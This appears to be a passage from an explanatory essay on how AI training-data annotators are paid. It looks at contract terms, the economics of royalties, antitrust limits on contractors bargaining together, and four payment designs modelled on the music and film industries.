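Canadian law may be a little more generous to preference labels, since it requires only that the skill and judgement involved be more than trivial. The legal scholar Tesh Dagne is studying whether data workers meet that standard. But authorship wouldn't necessarily bring them any money. Adediji points out in *Dr. Tesh Dagne Shines a Light on the Unseen Hands* that employment status or a contract decides who owns what they make. In the Ross case, for example, the winner was the publisher, not the editors who wrote the headnotes.

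### What contributors sign away

Workers who accept Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* agree that everything they produce is a "work made for hire", which the requester owns as soon as they do the task. American law allows this for only certain kinds of work by independent contractors, so workers also agree to transfer any rights they still hold "without the right to any compensation".

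Under Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, annotators transfer their labels, classifications and notes as soon as they create them and give up any right to credit. They also accept that they have no rights or interest in models trained on their work.

Mercor has its contractors sign a similar document, the Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement. Contractors can read it before signing and can refuse to sign, but they can't change any of its terms. Mercor says it uses the same terms for everyone "to ensure fairness and consistency". A physicist who insisted on a 1% royalty on a set of demonstrations would therefore have to turn down the job.

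Copyright alone wouldn't help these contributors much, because they would sign it away. People can also receive royalties without owning copyright. Hollywood screenwriters usually don't own their scripts, but their union's contracts entitle them to residuals, which are recurring payments for a studio's reuse of a film or programme. A statute gives session musicians their share of webcasting royalties. A vendor could promise royalties on labels by changing its standard contract, but it currently has little reason to.

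### Half a cent for an hour of care

Suppose an annotator spends an extra hour checking facts, and the better labels eventually bring the AI company another $1,000. The company gives 5% of its revenue to contributors, and 10,000 of them share it equally. The careful annotator receives

$$\frac{0.05 \times \$1{,}000}{10{,}000} = \$0.005$$

or half a cent. If the hour is worth $20 to the annotator, the royalty gives no reason to spend it on checking.

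Each person might still want the others to work the extra hour. If all 10,000 did so with the same result, revenue would rise by $10 million and each person would receive $50, which is $30 more than the hour was worth to them. But anyone who skipped the hour would still receive almost $50.

A larger royalty doesn't solve this. Even if contributors received all the extra revenue, the careful annotator's share would be ten cents. The group would have to shrink to 50 people to make the hour worthwhile, or to two people at the original 5%. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of the problem. If a team can observe only its joint output and divides all of it among its members, no rule for dividing it will get everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team.

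Another advantage of a small group is that its members can watch each other. Five doctors who draft a rubric together will notice if one of them never reads the cases. Annotators mostly work alone and may never learn who else is on the project.

The company could instead divide the money according to the quality of each person's labels. If the careful annotator received the whole $50, the hour would be worth it. But the company would first need to measure quality, with test questions, repeated pairs or expert review. Once it has measured quality, it can pay a bonus straight away.

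The delay makes a royalty a more expensive way to buy the same effort. Suppose the $50 arrives after two years, and only if the model succeeds, which has a 60% chance. Suppose also that the annotator would accept $80 now in place of $100 a year from now. Today the promise is worth

$$\$50 \times 0.6 \times 0.8^2 = \$19.20$$

so it falls just short of the $20 that the hour costs. A certain bonus of $21 would do more. The chance of payment could be a good deal lower than 60%, too, if Lambert is right that millions of dollars' worth of purchased preference data never makes it into a final model. Annotators have no control over that.

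Paying contributors later makes more sense when the quality of their work only becomes clear later. A company may need six months to learn that one safety test exposes real failures and another never does. It could then pay the better test's writer a bonus. This works for rubrics and tests because the company can evaluate each one separately, but the effect of a single contributor's preference labels is usually too small to measure.

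### Reasons other than care

Some supporters of royalties expect them to improve the data anyway. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, write that people provide better data when they "have a stake in the gains". In a pool of 10,000 people, each person's share would be too small for the money to explain such an effect. Any improvement would have to come from contributors feeling that the project is partly theirs.

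People can feel that way without a royalty. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes a project in which the Indian group Tattle paid journalists, social workers, psychologists and others 1,200 rupees an hour to help build a safety test. Fewer people took part than Tattle had budgeted for, so at the end it shared out the leftover money, an extra 932 rupees (about $10.50) per workshop. In interviews, most contributors said the project's goals had mattered more to them than the pay. The extra money came too late to make anyone more careful. Sharing it was a decent way to treat people, and perhaps that is reason enough to do it. But these contributors chose a cause they believed in, so they are a poor guide to how people who rank advertisements for $16 an hour would respond.

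The fairness argument for royalties is that a model can earn money for years from work the company paid for once. A block of flats also brings in rent for years after the builder has been paid, and few people think the builder should get a share. Annotators have a further complaint, because they may be training a system that will take over their work. A royalty would partly insure them against that, as it would pay most when the models that replaced them were doing well.

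A royalty protects contributors less well against other risks. If a company expects to pay $2 an hour in royalties, it may cut the wage from $20 to $18. Contributors would then bear part of the risk that the product fails, which investors can usually bear more easily. Contributors who need the money soon would be sensible to prefer the $20 wage.

A company could also use royalties to keep experienced people, for instance by limiting royalties to those still contributing after a year. A loyalty bonus would be simpler and wouldn't depend on sales. But many contributors don't leave by choice. The people on Musen lost their work because Mercor ended the project.

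The bargaining power contributors would gain from a royalty system may matter more than the payments. To collect royalties, they would need an organisation that can identify them and inspect a company's accounts. That organisation could also negotiate over time limits and unpaid training.

### What each view of annotators implies about pay

Coyne doesn't discuss pay in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, but his account of what annotators are for has consequences for what they are owed. He argues that they may extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Each of these resembles an older kind of work:

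| View of annotators | Comparable role | What they seem to be owed |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | A session musician who follows the producer's instructions | Pay for their time, clear instructions and paid training |
| Evidence about facts | An expert witness | A fee that reflects their knowledge, time to check, and perhaps a bonus for accuracy |
| Evidence about people's preferences | A survey respondent | The same pay whatever they answer |
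| Authority | A juror or legislator | The same pay whatever they decide, and a company that follows the decision |

The case for a royalty is weakest when annotators judge style. Coyne argues that companies have property rights in their models and have reputations to protect, so they may fairly decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. An annotator who applies the company's taste provides a service. Nothing about that work requires the company to share profits, though the two sides can still agree to do so.

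A royalty creates a conflict of interest when annotators supply evidence. Most American courts forbid parties to pay an expert witness a share of the winnings, since that gives the witness a reason to slant the testimony. Annotators with a large enough stake in subscriptions would have a similar reason to prefer flattering answers that keep customers paying. A share of half a cent is too small to have this effect, but any share large enough to make people careful might also bias them.

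The authority view supports giving annotators influence more than giving them money. Coyne compares a random, representative group of annotators to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the company. People would object to legislators who held shares in a firm they regulated. And if the annotators' authority comes from representing everyone else, they have no better claim to the profits than the people they represent. A tax that funded public services would fit this view better than a royalty for the few people selected.

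Coyne recommends handling different questions in different ways. He would use evidence to decide the right dose of a medicine, but leave it to representatives of the public to decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed election. If one contributor judges both, a company could pay a bonus for accuracy on the doses and a flat fee for the election question, because a bonus for the "right" answer there would defeat the purpose of consulting representatives of the public.

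He also warns that companies may claim to defer to annotators while keeping control, and so look less responsible for harm. Royalties could add to that impression by making contributors look like partners in a product they can't change.

### Data as labour

The idea that people should bargain over their data comes from proposals to treat data as labour. On this view, companies acquire valuable data through billions of small exchanges in which each person has almost no bargaining power. Paid annotators are already workers by any ordinary definition, so treating data as labour makes a bigger difference for chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without pay.

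Vincent and colleagues also argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition drives its price towards zero and the people who produce it can't recover their costs. They want trusted organisations to negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting on behalf of large groups of producers. Their main examples are journalists, researchers and artists, whose work AI companies can often copy from the web.

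Unlike music, preference labels are usually kept secret by the company that ordered them. Competition from other annotators, and from AI labels that cost a cent or two, therefore holds down an annotator's pay much more than copying does. An organisation of annotators would need to influence who does the next batch of work, because it couldn't earn much by licensing past labels.

In a later essay, Vincent argues that AI companies may gain from stricter rules too, since rivals train on their chatbots' answers. In his example, a laboratory risks losing $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper copy of its model. It supports rules that stop the copying but cost it $3 billion in payments for data, which leaves it $2 billion better off. Such a laboratory might have its own reasons to pay contributors, though nothing would oblige it to share those gains with annotators. Vincent also acknowledges that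 data one group shares openly can weaken another group's bargaining position, and that stricter rules would mean people have to pay for more knowledge.

So far, intermediaries have collected most of the money. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found that only seven of 24 major data deals paid the people who created the data. Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists were among those who got nothing. The paper describes data unions as still at an early stage.

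### Bargaining together as independent contractors

According to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*, contributors can turn down any project, so each can refuse a rate of $15. But if they all agree to refuse until Outlier pays $25, they may be breaking the law.

American employees have a legal right to form a union and bargain. The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors, and antitrust law generally treats them as separate businesses, which are not allowed to agree on prices. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who took court appointments to defend poor clients in Washington, D.C., stopped accepting new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing.

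Contributors may have a defence, because antitrust law exempts some labour disputes. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston applied the exemption to Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race because they wanted higher pay. The court held that the exemption could cover independent contractors in a dispute over pay for their labour. Annotators also sell labour, but the decision binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and part of New England, and Outlier and Mercor are based in California.

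Because of the jockeys' case, it matters somewhat in law whether data is treated as labour. A group that demands higher pay for rating answers resembles the jockeys, but one that sets a price for licensing its members' data is more like sellers who fix the price of a product, and may need the kind of court supervision that ASCAP has.

There are several ways around the problem:

- **Employee status.** The lawsuits over misclassification could help, but California's test for wage claims differs from the federal test for union rights, so a win on one wouldn't settle the other.
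- **A safe harbour.** Vincent and colleagues want the government to specify which kinds of joint bargaining over information are lawful.
- **State supervision.** A state can authorise and oversee bargaining that federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid. Massachusetts voters approved such a system for ride-hailing drivers in 2024.
- **A cooperative.** Contributors could form a company that employs them and sells labels at one price, as any other vendor does.

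Europe is more permissive. Under the European Commission's 2022 guidelines, self-employed people who work alone through digital labour platforms can bargain over working conditions without breaching EU competition rules. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also points to Spain's Riders Law, which requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. This kind of disclosure could help annotators understand the productivity metrics that many of them find mysterious.

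Confidentiality terms create a more basic difficulty, because it is hard to organise people who aren't supposed to tell each other what they earn. Claru AI's agreement requires annotators to keep project details secret and lists compensation among those details. If the agreement is read literally, two annotators who compared their rates could both be in breach.

### Four designs

Each of these designs borrows a different part of the music or film business:

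| Design | How contributors would be paid | Does it reward care? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | A charge on AI companies, divided among everyone who registers | No | It needs a new law |
| Session-musician style fund | A fixed share of data spending, divided by hours worked | No | Vendors have no reason to agree |
| Resale royalties | A share of each later sale | Hardly, if many people share it | Buyers want exclusive rights |
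| Union wages with residuals | A minimum wage, plus a payment for reuse | Indirectly, by allowing enough time | Contractors' limited right to bargain |

#### A pooled levy

*ASCAP for AI*, a proposal for writers and artists, would have AI companies pay into a pool according to their total revenue and the number of queries they handle. Small start-ups and non-profit research would be exempt. Platforms that receive royalties for their users' posts would have to try to pass on at least 60%. Without a similar rule for vendors, Mercor and Scale could keep the money meant for contributors. The RSL Collective already offers AI companies a collective licence to online publishers' content, with a payment to publishers each time their content helps to generate an answer, but annotators have nothing to license through it.

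A levy of 0.1% on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $10 million, or $100 for each of 100,000 contributors. The levy should depend on revenue or queries, not on the number of human labels. A 30-cent charge on a label that costs $1.30 would make it 23% more expensive and encourage companies to replace people with AI even faster. The administrators would also have to find everyone entitled to a share, including people who worked for three weeks under a vendor that has since closed. The MLC struggles to do this for songs, even with a public database.

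#### A fund like the session musicians'

A fund could avoid some of these problems by collecting money when the work is done. A vendor with a typical $500,000 contract might set aside 5%, or $25,000. If 100 people worked on the contract, they would receive an average of $250 each. An administrator chosen jointly by vendors and contributors could divide the money by hours worked, so nobody would have to estimate anyone's influence on a model.

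Session musicians get their 5% from royalties that webcasters already have to pay. AI companies pay no comparable royalty on their models, so the fund's money would have to come from the price of the data and wouldn't grow if the model succeeded. Instead of sending everyone $250, the fund might be more useful as insurance that pays people for the hours they spend waiting for tasks or for the weeks between projects. A levy on future profits can't do this as quickly.

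#### Resale royalties

Karya's arrangement could extend from speech to general demonstrations or tests of medical knowledge, which many buyers can use. For preference labels, contributors would usually do better to ask for a share of the extra amount a buyer pays for exclusive rights. If exclusivity raises the price of a contract from $500,000 to $800,000, half the increase split among 100 people is $1,500 each, paid at once with no need to track later sales.

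#### Union wages with residuals

The film industry offers the closest precedent for people who don't own what they make. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recounts that in 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. Union pressure also won *Le Monde*'s journalists 25% of the revenue from the newspaper's AI deals, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data*.

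For annotators, the wage terms would probably matter most. A union could demand paid training, pay for time spent waiting, and time limits long enough to check the facts. These terms would remove some of the penalties for working carefully, though they wouldn't reward care directly. A company could add an accuracy bonus for tasks that have a right answer.

The residual could depend on reuse, which is simpler than influence. STIM requires a new licence when a company retrains a music model, and a union could similarly ask for 10% of the original fee whenever a company trains a new model on old labels. An annotator who made 2,000 labels at $1.30 each would earn $2,600 at first and $260 for each reuse. The union would need access to training records to check for reuse, and the company could avoid the payment by buying new labels or using AI to make them.

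A vendor with contributors in 52 countries can also send ordinary comparisons elsewhere within days. Hollywood writers, by contrast, can stop production because studios need new scripts from people with scarce skills. Among feedback workers, specialists such as doctors, lawyers and speakers of less common languages are harder to replace, so they have the best chance of winning a contract like this.
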